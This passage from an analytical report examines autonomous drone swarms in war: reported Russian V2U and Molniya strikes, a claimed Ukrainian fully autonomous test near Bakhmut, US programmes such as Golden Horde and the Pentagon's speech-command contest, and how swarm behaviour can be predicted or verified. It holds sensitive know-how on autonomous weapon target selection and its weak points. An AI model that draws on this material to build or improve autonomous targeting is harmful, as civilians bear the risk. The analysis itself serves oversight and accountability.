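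A known weakness of the scheme is that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take its place in the order, and the drones behind may then move up too. Suppose that red, orange and yellow drones have found a tank, a rocket launcher and an artillery piece, in that order of priority. Red hits the tank, but smoke hides this from orange. Orange might then take red's place and dive at the burning tank, just as other soldiers arrive to help the crew. Yellow might take orange's place and attack the launcher, and the artillery piece would escape. Somebody chose the colours and priorities before launch, but the smoke would have changed which targets the drones hit.

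Whether an operator could intervene seems to depend on when Russia built the drone. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* describes a version that an operator could fly manually over a Ukrainian mobile network, using a SIM card. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications systems that would suggest operator control.

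The missing parts are better evidence than any statement about what the drone can do, because an operator cannot steer a drone that has no receiver. But they don't prove that the software chose the targets, since a drone without a receiver could also fly to coordinates that somebody entered before launch. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore also notes that the drones carry enough computing power to run recognition software, and that in combat they seemed to select targets independently and to use visual markings for "swarm-like coordination". It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and continues to develop its use despite civilian casualties.

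One incident shows how hard it is to establish who chose a V2U's target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* relays Beskrestnov's account of seven V2Us that formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025 and then reportedly dived at a cluster of cars and people in the market. If software chose the market, it either badly misread the scene or had a target profile much broader than tanks and launchers. But the version of the V2U that Ukraine described a few weeks later could be controlled manually, so a person may have seen the market through a camera and picked it, and the attack would have looked the same from the ground.

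### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

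Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software chose the final aim point, probably a propane tank. According to Meduza's summary of their evidence, the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting radio signals. The investigators also found Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. The module from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and officials say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

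This evidence is more detailed than that for any other strike in which software reportedly chose the aim point, but most of it comes from one side in the war. *New York Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed their modules, which Nvidia confirmed from the photographs were Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

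The drone flew in a group of about six, but there's no good evidence that they formed a swarm. They can't have coordinated by radio if none of them was transmitting. They could have watched one another as V2Us reportedly do, but Meduza mentions no markings on their wings. Six drones launched at about the same time with the same programme would have arrived as a group even without coordinating.

The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached its presumed target. The three people may have died because of that failure rather than the software's choice of aim point. An operator who had selected the same propane tank in advance could have caused the same deaths if the drone had flown itself into the building. A pilot with a live camera might have avoided the building or seen the people near it.

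Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is true of the propane tanks, but the operators had also selected a petrol station in a city. They could expect drivers and staff to be there whichever tank the software selected. Their choice of place therefore determined much more than the hypothetical operator's choice of six square kilometres.

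### The test near Bakhmut

The most extreme claim concerns a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. Ten quadcopters with no link to any operator flew to a designated area, searched it with on-board software and attacked what they found. At least two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who spoke to *New Scientist*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a Ukrainian summary of the *New Scientist* and *Ars Technica* reports on the test, adds that the drones sent back no video. People later flew ordinary drones over the area to inspect the results, which Kokhanovskyy described as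 "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Nobody has published footage or other proof, and the deaths were inferred from that later inspection. The test took place during a Ukrainian counterattack, so other weapons could have killed soldiers and destroyed a truck in the same area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

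Small Wars Journal and Castellanos-Jankiewicz both call the ten drones a swarm, but neither offers evidence that the drones coordinated. Kokhanovskyy's description fits ten separate drones equally well, each flying to the same area, searching it and diving at the first thing it recognised. Two such drones could have attacked the same truck because neither had any information about the other. Verbruggen would call such a group a proto-swarm. The test is therefore weak evidence about swarms, even if the account of "Terminator mode", the name for the drones' autonomous setting, is entirely true.

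There is also some doubt whether the drones chose their own targets. McAuliffe points to reports that they were preprogrammed. That could mean only that somebody entered the search area and routine in advance, which any such weapon needs. It could also mean that somebody entered the positions of known targets, in which case a person chose them.

If Kokhanovskyy is right, the people who ran the test chose the area and the moment, and left the rest to the drones. The software must have had some target profile to recognise anything as a target, but "everything will be dead" suggests that the profile excluded little. The hypothetical operator, by contrast, limited her swarm to armoured vehicles.

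### Has fully autonomous combat arrived?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia as established cases of machines killing autonomously, and uses them to argue for a treaty. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* is sceptical. It argues that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication with that operator.

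Part of the disagreement is about how common these weapons are. McAuliffe writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, and that reports suggest drones with any autonomous targeting or guidance make up only a small percentage of the millions used so far. But she accepts that Russia reportedly fielded a fully autonomous model, the V2U, in early 2025. She and CSIS could therefore give opposite answers to the question in the heading while agreeing on most of the facts. The Institute for the Study of War's generalisation probably fits the vast majority of drones in Ukraine, but it doesn't fit a V2U that has no means of receiving an order.

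Ukraine's position is unclear. McAuliffe cites defence ministry rules that require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told reporters that his soldiers use drones that track targets and guide themselves over the last metres, but none that select and strike targets without an operator, according to 24tv.ua. But in July 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot, though it had not mass-produced the drone. Meduza describes these strikes as tests and knows of no reported deaths. Unless the ministry's rules have an exception for tests, Ukraine has broken them.

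The American-made Hornet, which Ukraine has used against Russian supply vehicles since the spring of 2026, is another disputed case. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that some experts think it can identify and strike targets completely autonomously. A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, says that a human always authorises the strike. The Hornet reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which an operator selects an object that software may have flagged, and the drone attacks it. The experts and the spokesman could both be right, because a drone can have an autonomous mode that its users leave switched off. Examining the hardware alone wouldn't show which mode they used on a given day.

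Weapons have probably chosen their own targets in combat, because the missing receivers and the contents of the recovered computers are hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that a *swarm* has done so is weaker. McAuliffe treats drones that hunt in packs and adapt to one another's messages as the next step, while CSIS already sees swarm-like coordination in the V2U. The evidence for that coordination is painted wings and observers' accounts of how the drones flew.

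The table sorts the cases by the last decision a person reportedly made about the target. "Launch alone" means somebody sent the drones to an area without any known limit on what they could attack there. The Zaporizhzhia case fits its row imperfectly because the "area" was a single petrol station.

| Last human decision | Case | Number of drones | Evidence of coordination between drones | Who says so |
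|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular target | Spider's Web, June 2025 | About 100 | None; the pilots coordinated | Lieber Institute, citing reports |
| A particular target | Pasika, in use by early 2026 | Not stated | Radio contact while they circle | The Straits Times, from the maker and a user |
| A particular target | Swarmer, since 2025 | Usually 3 | Bombers settle the order and timing of attacks | *Drone Swarms Go to War*, from press reporting |
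| A class of target in an area | V2U, since early 2025 | 2 to about 7 | Coloured wings and observed group flight | CSIS, from Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |
| A class of target in an area | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | About 6 | None beyond flying as a group | Meduza, from Ukrainian investigators |
| Launch alone | Bakhmut, about mid-2024 | 10 | None | Small Wars Journal, from one manufacturer |
| Unknown | Gaza, 2021 | Not stated | Unclear | The Straits Times |

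## What human control do military swarm programmes promise?

Armed forces and developers promise different levels of human control, from an operator who approves every target to one who starts the swarm and then monitors it. Their trials have mostly shown that drones can coordinate and hit targets. They provide much less evidence on whether the operator could notice and correct a mistake.

Military swarm programmes promise four kinds of human control. An operator may approve each target, approve several targets at once, set an area and a class of target (as the hypothetical operator did with her box and armoured vehicles), or only supervise and step in if something goes wrong.

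### The early American trials

In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 Perdix microdrones over California. "They are going to do their own thing," an Air Force official who oversaw the programme told reporters, as Verbruggen recounts in *Drone swarms* (2021). The drones chose their own flight paths but carried no weapons.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed with OFFSET, short for Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics. Its final experiment in 2021 involved more than 300 air and ground robots across two test systems, so no one person controlled them all. These robots were unarmed too. OFFSET is now most useful for what researchers learned about operators' workload.

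Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme, did involve bombs. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a standard guided weapon, with radios and software that let them share data in flight and divide up targets. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two of them. Verbruggen writes that the mission failed because "the wrong target was bombed", which sounds as if the software mistook one thing for another. The Air Force's own account, in Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021), describes a different failure:

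1. The bombs' sensors detected a GPS jammer.
2. Their software checked it against "rules of engagement" that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, and ranked it below other targets.
3. The bombs settled on the two targets with the highest priority.
4. Because of a faulty software load, the new target locations never reached the navigation system.
5. Both bombs hit a preset failsafe location instead.

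The laboratory's version is probably right, because it is much more detailed and admits a basic mistake, although the laboratory also had reason to prefer a loading error to a bad choice of target. Verbruggen is correct that the bombs missed their intended target, but "wrong target" implies that the target was badly chosen, when the fault apparently came after that choice.

This matters because the promised control covered only what the software could choose. Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* reports that the system picks only from set "plays" and "cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". That may well have held in December 2020, when the bombs picked two permitted targets but then flew somewhere else. A rule about what the software may pick does not protect against a fault between picking and steering. The failsafe location did offer some protection,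 as long as it was clear of people.

The laboratory called the bombs "semi-autonomous" because they follow preloaded rules and an approved list of plays. By that reasoning, the hypothetical operator's swarm would also be only semi-autonomous. The bombs behaved similarly in their second test, in February 2021. Four of them identified a "pop-up" target, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021). People had set the limits and priorities in advance, so Golden Horde belongs with the programmes in which a person sets the area and target class.

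The last test, in May 2021, gave people some influence during the flight. A ground station sent six bombs a new high-priority target while they were in the air, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The test's three objectives didn't include calling the bombs off, which would have been a better test of control. None of the laboratory's accounts mentions civilians or decoys near the targets. The first test included a jammer, but the bombs treated it as a possible target, and the laboratory doesn't report that it disrupted their radio links.

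### From Replicator to Project Agincourt

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 and aimed to deliver large numbers of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, according to Army Technology. In November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototypes of the software needed to coordinate these systems. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) describes the goal as "swarms of hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets". Anduril's software was supposed to coordinate thousands of them even without communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command also promised resilience against jamming.

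The programmes' promises are about scale and toughness. The same coordination software could serve an operator who names every target or one who names none. But a developer who promises that drones will keep working without communications can't also promise that a person will approve each target they find. Once out of contact, the drones have to hold fire, attack only targets that a person approved earlier, or pick their own.

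Some of the Navy's trials in 2025 failed at the much simpler task of operating drone boats reliably. In May, about 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a better response to a fault than sailing on, but for a while nobody could command the boats, and they nearly became a danger to other vessels. Reuters reported that in another test off California in July, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

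Other organisations have taken over Replicator's work. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command, continues some of it, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

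ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the office behind Agincourt has already supplied US forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026, but the figure doesn't show that they fly as swarms. The office's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Whether that favours systems that people can control depends on what the exercises measure. If hits are the only measure, a drone that waits for approval will look worse than one that doesn't.

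### Commanding a swarm by speech

In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the Navy opened a $100 million contest for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of drones. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of DAWG, said he wanted commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

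Effects, constraints, timing and priorities are roughly what the hypothetical operator set when she drew her box. An operator could also name one particular tank aloud, but the contest seems designed mainly for operators who set an area and a class of target. Calling the operator the ethical decision maker doesn't specify which decisions she makes.

The Pentagon's sample command for its drone swarm contest is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", where USVs are unmanned boats. The operator can check that the boats have obeyed by watching them on a map. The later stages of the contest are harder to check. They cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to the Bloomberg report *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* in the Los Angeles Times (2026). If a commander orders the swarm to destroy the air defences along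 a coast by noon, software has to decide what counts as an air defence and how far inland the coast goes.

OpenAI's model appears in at least two of the successful bids. People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that it would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets. Some defence officials also want to restrict generative AI to translation. This limit is sensible but protects less than it seems to, because when an operator controls a swarm by specifying an area and a target class, the translated instruction contains both. If the software turns "the trucks by the bridge" into "all trucks within two kilometres of the bridge", it widens the attack even though it has no authority over targets. The operator could catch the error if the instruction is displayed on a map before launch and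 they take the time to look.

Other companies chose different levels of involvement. The Decoder reports that SpaceX and xAI are working on the entire project. Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic also submitted a proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), while demanding guarantees that the Pentagon would not use the company's AI to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon rejected such restrictions and insisted that it could use commercial AI in any way US law allows. A supplier's promise about human control therefore provides little assurance unless the Pentagon has agreed to it.

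By November 2026 the Pentagon was advertising software that "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to a Navy SEAL quoted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon will publish results only when the contest ends. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload. That criterion is ambiguous, because her workload could fall if the display is clearer, which would support Donovan's promise, or if the software leaves her fewer decisions to make, which would not.

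NODA AI, one of the companies in an OpenAI-linked bid, announced an apparently separate $100 million contract in August for software that commands mixed fleets. NODA AI (2026) promises that when communications degrade, missions go on "in accordance with the commander's intent", and points out that commanders have always trusted subordinates to carry out their intent. The company is using the soldiers' argument about mission command to sell its software. A captain who is ordered to blow up a bridge and then loses radio contact can work out that the general wouldn't want it blown up while refugees are crossing it. To show that software can do this, testers would have to change the situation after the link fails, so that following the original order becomes wrong.

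### Three targets in Florida

On the day the speech contest opened, American troops at Camp Blanding in Florida destroyed three separate targets with three drones under one operator, each carrying a warhead made to pierce heavy armour. The test used software from Auterion and previewed Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme for trying out AI-enabled ways of fighting. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* relays the company's claim that the operator could "assign objectives and authorize lethal effects" while the software handled navigation, formation and guidance. In a Swarm Forge video described by The Straits Times, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest.

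This is a stronger promise than any in the speech contest. A person approved the three targets either one by one or all at once, but the descriptions don't make clear which. They also don't mention jamming, civilians or decoys. If the only objects on the range were targets, the operator could not have approved a wrong one.

Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, describes the aim as "collapsing the kill chain" until the enemy has no time to react. A faster attack also leaves the operator less time to change her mind if a bus comes round the corner, though it doesn't make her original choice any worse.

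The American company Shield AI and the European drone maker Destinus make a similar promise. According to UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities*, their drones carry out the final manoeuvre by themselves but "on operator command", so a person apparently approves each attack. The companies plan to try coordinated strikes in Ukraine next. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, advertises a "fully autonomous collaborative swarm mission", which suggests that people only supervise. The mission was part of a demonstration of software for fighting other drones. The case for letting software choose targets is stronger there, because the intended targets have nobody on board.

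### The Swedish drone and its map

In September 2026 news sites reported that a NATO-backed drone in Sweden had chosen its own target and bombed it. Amir (2026) adds in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map to do so. It was a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors with software from Scaleout, a Swedish startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, it searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above everything else it had detected, flew there and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. NATO has not ordered the weapon, and its backing consisted of €100,000 from its start-up accelerator, plus training and access to test sites.

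People had set the mission's parameters, including the kind of vehicle to attack, and a pilot stood by to take over. Human control therefore consisted of specifying an area and a target class, with some supervision. The test used only one drone, so it provided no evidence about coordination, but it is still relevant because an operator with twelve drones would rely on each of them to do what this one did.

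Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate Swedish demonstration and explains how Scaleout's software ranks targets. A weighted formula scores everything the drone has detected, and the drone pursues whatever scores highest. If it detects something with a higher score during the mission, it can switch targets without human approval.

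The company doesn't publish the formula, but a simple invented one shows what could happen. Suppose the score is the target's importance multiplied by the software's confidence that it has recognised the target correctly. A radar vehicle has an importance of 1.0 and a command vehicle 0.7. In fog, the drone recognises the radar vehicle with a confidence of 0.60 and the command vehicle, which is nearer, with 0.90. The command vehicle scores 0.63 and the radar vehicle 0.60, so the drone heads for the command vehicle. Then the fog thins, confidence in the radar vehicle rises to 0.65, and the drone turns towards that vehicle instead, without any change to the importance values a person set.

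Scaleout advertises that there was "no operator in the loop" during the pursuit. The Pentagon, promoting a similar division of labour to the public, describes the operator as central. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a person who sets the terms of a mission is central to planning it but doesn't choose the vehicle.

The drone in the September reports dropped a real explosive, and Scaleout admits that heavy fog in its own demonstration "challenged our object detection models". But neither demonstration is known to have included jamming. The bombing mission didn't need communications, but a pilot can take over only through a working link, so presumably nobody was blocking the link completely. Scaleout doesn't mention civilians or decoys either. A snowplough in the fog, for example, would have been a harder test of whether the human-drawn map and the target profile were enough.

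### Ukraine, Russia and China

The Ukrainian systems Pasika and Swarmer, which soldiers already use in combat, leave the choice of targets to the operator. The Straits Times reports that the company behind Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, compared with the usual three. If one operator still has to mark every target, most of the 25 drones will be left waiting. Militaries will be strongly tempted to let the operator approve targets in batches, or to let the drones start attacking without waiting for approval.

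Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, openly aims for "massively scalable autonomy", in which vast numbers of drones would fly and find targets on their own, leaving people to supervise. But some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because it's hard to scale up the radio networks that let them share data.

Kateryna Bondar argues in Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* that Russia is well on its way to having swarms. The evidence about human control in Russia's programme comes more from wreckage than from promises. Wreckage of the V2U drone suggests that people choose only the class of target, but it can't show what the Russian army tells its operators to check before launch.

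China's early swarm projects resemble Perdix. Academics and a company reportedly flew 67 drones together in 2016, and Verbruggen counted Chinese naval swarms among the projects that had not produced a true swarm by 2021. This work is too old and too unlike an attack to show who would choose the targets of a Chinese swarm today.

Developers make their most definite promises of human approval for small groups of drones. They tend to be vaguer about the human role in larger fleets or in missions without communications.

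| Current programme | Stated human role | Likely kind of control | What the trials involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge, with Auterion | "authorize lethal effects" | Approves each target or a group | Three armed drones; no jamming, civilians or decoys reported |
| Shield AI and Destinus | "on operator command" | Approves each target | Conditions unclear; next phase planned for Ukraine |
| Pasika and Swarmer | The operator identifies or marks targets | Approves each target | Combat use, with no independent study |
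| Replicator's coordination software | Unclear | Could be any of the four | Boats running Lattice idled in a Navy exercise |
| Speech contest | "the ethical decision maker" | Sets area and target class | Live tests; results unpublished |
| NODA AI | "commander's intent" | Sets area and target class | Conditions unclear |
| Swedish drone | "no operator in the loop" | Sets area and target class, with a pilot in reserve | One drone with an explosive; no jamming, civilians or decoys reported |
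| V2U | Unclear | Sets area and target class | Combat use; evidence mostly from wreckage |
| The Fourth Law | "massively scalable autonomy" | Only supervises | An ambition, not a trial |
| Lockheed Martin | "fully autonomous" | Only supervises | Software for use against other drones |

### A harder trial

It would not be hard to design a trial that tests these promises under difficult conditions. The organisers could park an ambulance and an inflatable tank among the real targets, jam some of the drones halfway through, and drive a few tractors into the area after launch. They would then record what the drones attacked, whether the operator noticed each problem, and whether her order to stop arrived in time.

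They would also need to repeat it many times. A drone that wrongly attacks one in every hundred civilian vehicles it meets could easily pass fifty without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a hundred, the organisers would need about 300 independent encounters without a wrongful attack, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The test in Florida had three targets, and its organisers reported no civilian vehicles.

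## Can a commander foresee what a swarm will do?

A commander can often foresee roughly how a swarm will behave as a group, and she can set limits on how much harm it can do. Foreseeing which person or object it will hit is much harder. All three forecasts are called predictability, so a manufacturer can truthfully call a swarm predictable without claiming that anyone knows whom it will attack.

### Pattern, harm and target

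Suppose the hypothetical operator's box contains fifteen armoured vehicles, and each of her twelve drones hits a different one. She could have predicted this pattern with some confidence, because the drones spread out, search and attack until they run out of warheads. But the pattern is the same for all 455 possible sets of twelve vehicles, so she could not have predicted from it which vehicles would be hit.

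Suppose two of the fifteen vehicles are parked against inhabited houses. If every combination is equally likely, the swarm hits both 63% of the time, one of them 34% of the time and neither 3% of the time. The operator could predict the pattern correctly on every mission without knowing how many families were in danger.

The commander can also know the maximum harm, twelve strikes, without knowing the pattern of those strikes. If she sends the drones after a particular tank, she knows the target but may not know who is in the building behind it.

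Predicting that a swarm will agree can be much easier than predicting what it will choose. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses trials in which 100 Kilobots, simple unarmed robots a few centimetres wide, chose between two identical sites. The trials diverged for hundreds of iterations, then converged on a strong majority for one site. After seeing a few trials, an observer could safely predict that a majority would form, but not which site would win, because the sites were identical. The paper's measure records only the size of the majority. If the sites were two lorries, the people inside would care only about which one the swarm chose.

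### Why twelve tested drones are not a tested swarm

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual robots' rules produce the group's behaviour. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, similarly states that swarm safety is "not merely an N-fold replication of single-agent safety".

A swarm's behaviour is hard to foresee partly because its drones can interact and combine in so many ways. Twelve drones form 66 pairs, and any pair may interact. If each drone can be in one of six states, such as searching, tracking or attacking, the group has 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations of states. This count excludes where the drones are and what is on the ground beneath them.

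Verbruggen notes that drones in a decentralised swarm also act on local information rather than a picture of the whole battlefield. A rule might tell each drone to follow its neighbours whenever its own camera image is unclear. This would look harmless in a test of one drone, which has no neighbours. In fog, even if every drone followed the rule correctly, one might turn towards a warm barn, a second might follow it, and a third might treat the movement of both as confirmation.

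Faults can spread in the same way. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a robot that kept its whole swarm from moving away because its wheels didn't turn but everything else worked. A robot that had failed completely might have done less damage, because the others would presumably have left it behind. Engineers who tested only for complete failures would have missed this problem.

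Some of the unpredictability is deliberate. Designers often make robots choose directions at random so that they cover an area without a central plan. Noise and delay can also change the swarm's pattern. In simulations in *Coherent Pattern Prediction in Swarms of Delay-Coupled Agents* (2012), a swarm travelling together in one direction broke up and settled into a ring when a delay was added to the interactions between its members. So even the easiest of the three forecasts can fail if the radio links are slower in battle than in testing.

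They may well be slower, because most swarm research happens in much easier conditions. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and 1% tested more than three drones outdoors. Even the outdoor demonstrations that Verbruggen reviewed in 2019 assumed good communications and used either simplified surroundings or smaller swarms.

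UNIDIR (2021) concludes that autonomous systems in general will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which it calls "known unknowns". A commander can be sure that some of these failures will happen but can't list them in advance.

### What engineers can prove

Engineers can address part of this problem without testing every situation in the field if they can prove mathematically that some kinds of behaviour never occur. This is called formal verification. A common form is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach.

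The 2.2 billion combinations make model checking difficult. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports that checking models close to the robots' real software was feasible only for swarms of fewer than four robots. Other methods can handle more robots but leave out the physics of their movement, which may be what causes the unexpected behaviour.

Some properties of a swarm don't depend on how many robots it has. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) shows how to find a "cutoff" number of agents. If a property holds for swarms up to that size, it holds for swarms of any size. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also gives a way to check safety for any number of agents, and one of its examples is a robot swarm attacking a position defended by a robot cannon.

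These proofs suit rules such as "there are never two robots in the restricted area". A commander would rather have a proof that her swarm never attacks an ambulance, but proving that would require assuming that the drones can tell ambulances from troop carriers. Whether they can depends on their cameras and on conditions such as mud, so it can't be established mathematically.

Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, builds limits on a system's behaviour into its design. The designer lists the events that can happen and marks the ones that software can block. A drone's software can block "release weapon" but not "lose contact with neighbour". A mathematical procedure then generates a software supervisor that keeps the system within the rules while blocking as little as possible. One rule might be that no drone releases its weapon unless somebody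 has approved the current target. The rule would hold for every sequence of events in the model, as long as the hardware carried out the supervisor's commands. But the model contains the same "recognise target" event whether the drone has correctly identified a tank or mistaken an excavator for one.

### From the model to real robots

Simulation takes less effort than proof and can include more of the physical world, but its results may not fully carry over to real robots. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* with five robots that fetch and carry in a cloakroom. One safety rule barred robots from a red zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, used the data to build models for a model checker, and then ran five trials with real robots in an arena 3.7 metres square.

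The swarm broke the rule at every level, which is not very surprising because the robots wandered at random and were not designed to avoid the fire exit. The difference in how often they broke it is more interesting. A robot was in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps in the model based on simple simulations, and in 46 of 200 in the model based on detailed ones. The real robots blocked the zone for an average of 73 seconds in 200-second trials.

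Five real trials are too few to measure the gap precisely, as Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge. They sensibly used their results to find a fault and propose a fix, such as a Bluetooth beacon at the exit. But even with five simple robots on a flat floor and nobody trying to interfere with them, a commander who had relied on the detailed simulation would have expected the blockage to last about two thirds as long as it did.

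Runtime limits avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require predicting what the swarm will do. Software on each drone checks for a few forbidden situations and intervenes when it detects one. The work by Phillips and colleagues is the best outdoor example. Each of their eight quadcopters repeatedly calculated a block of space containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcast it to the others. When a drone detected that its block overlapped another's, it braked and hovered.

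The researchers then ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The software detected all 140 collisions they tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, even though only about 60% of the messages arrived.

This result is impressive, but it depends on conditions that an enemy would try to disrupt. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if 40% of messages go missing, at least one of five in a row will get through 99% of the time, because 1 − 0.4⁵ is about 0.99. This assumes that each loss is independent of the others, but a jammer that blocks the channel for three seconds stops all five. The drones also rely on satellite navigation for their clocks and positions. The drones' computers could in theory handle checks for 3,968 drones, but the researchers expect the radio network to fail with far fewer.

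Other recent designs come with similar conditions. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that simulated drones never come too close to one another if they start far enough apart and each drone's safety filter finds a permitted move at every step. When those conditions fail, "safety becomes an empirical matter". *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) puts a safety monitor on separate hardware, where faults in the swarm software can't affect it. It calculates that fewer than one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours is "theoretically achievable", but the design has yet to be tested on representative hardware.

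None of these works is about choosing targets, but the approach could be useful for weapons. A monitor could block any strike outside the box, after the fortieth minute or within 300 metres of a known hospital. Such limits would reduce the range of harm whatever the rest of the software did. The commander still wouldn't know which vehicle the swarm would hit, and the limits couldn't protect a family on a tractor whose position nobody had entered.

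### Can people read a swarm?

A swarm might be predictable in principle even if its commander can't predict it. Researchers have mostly used dots on a screen to test whether people can predict what a swarm will do.

People are fairly good at recognising what a swarm is doing. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed participants three kinds of movement amid background noise: rendezvous, where the robots gather at one point; flocking, where they travel together; and dispersion, where they spread out. Participants recognised all three well, rendezvous most easily, and viewing time affected how well they recognised flocking.

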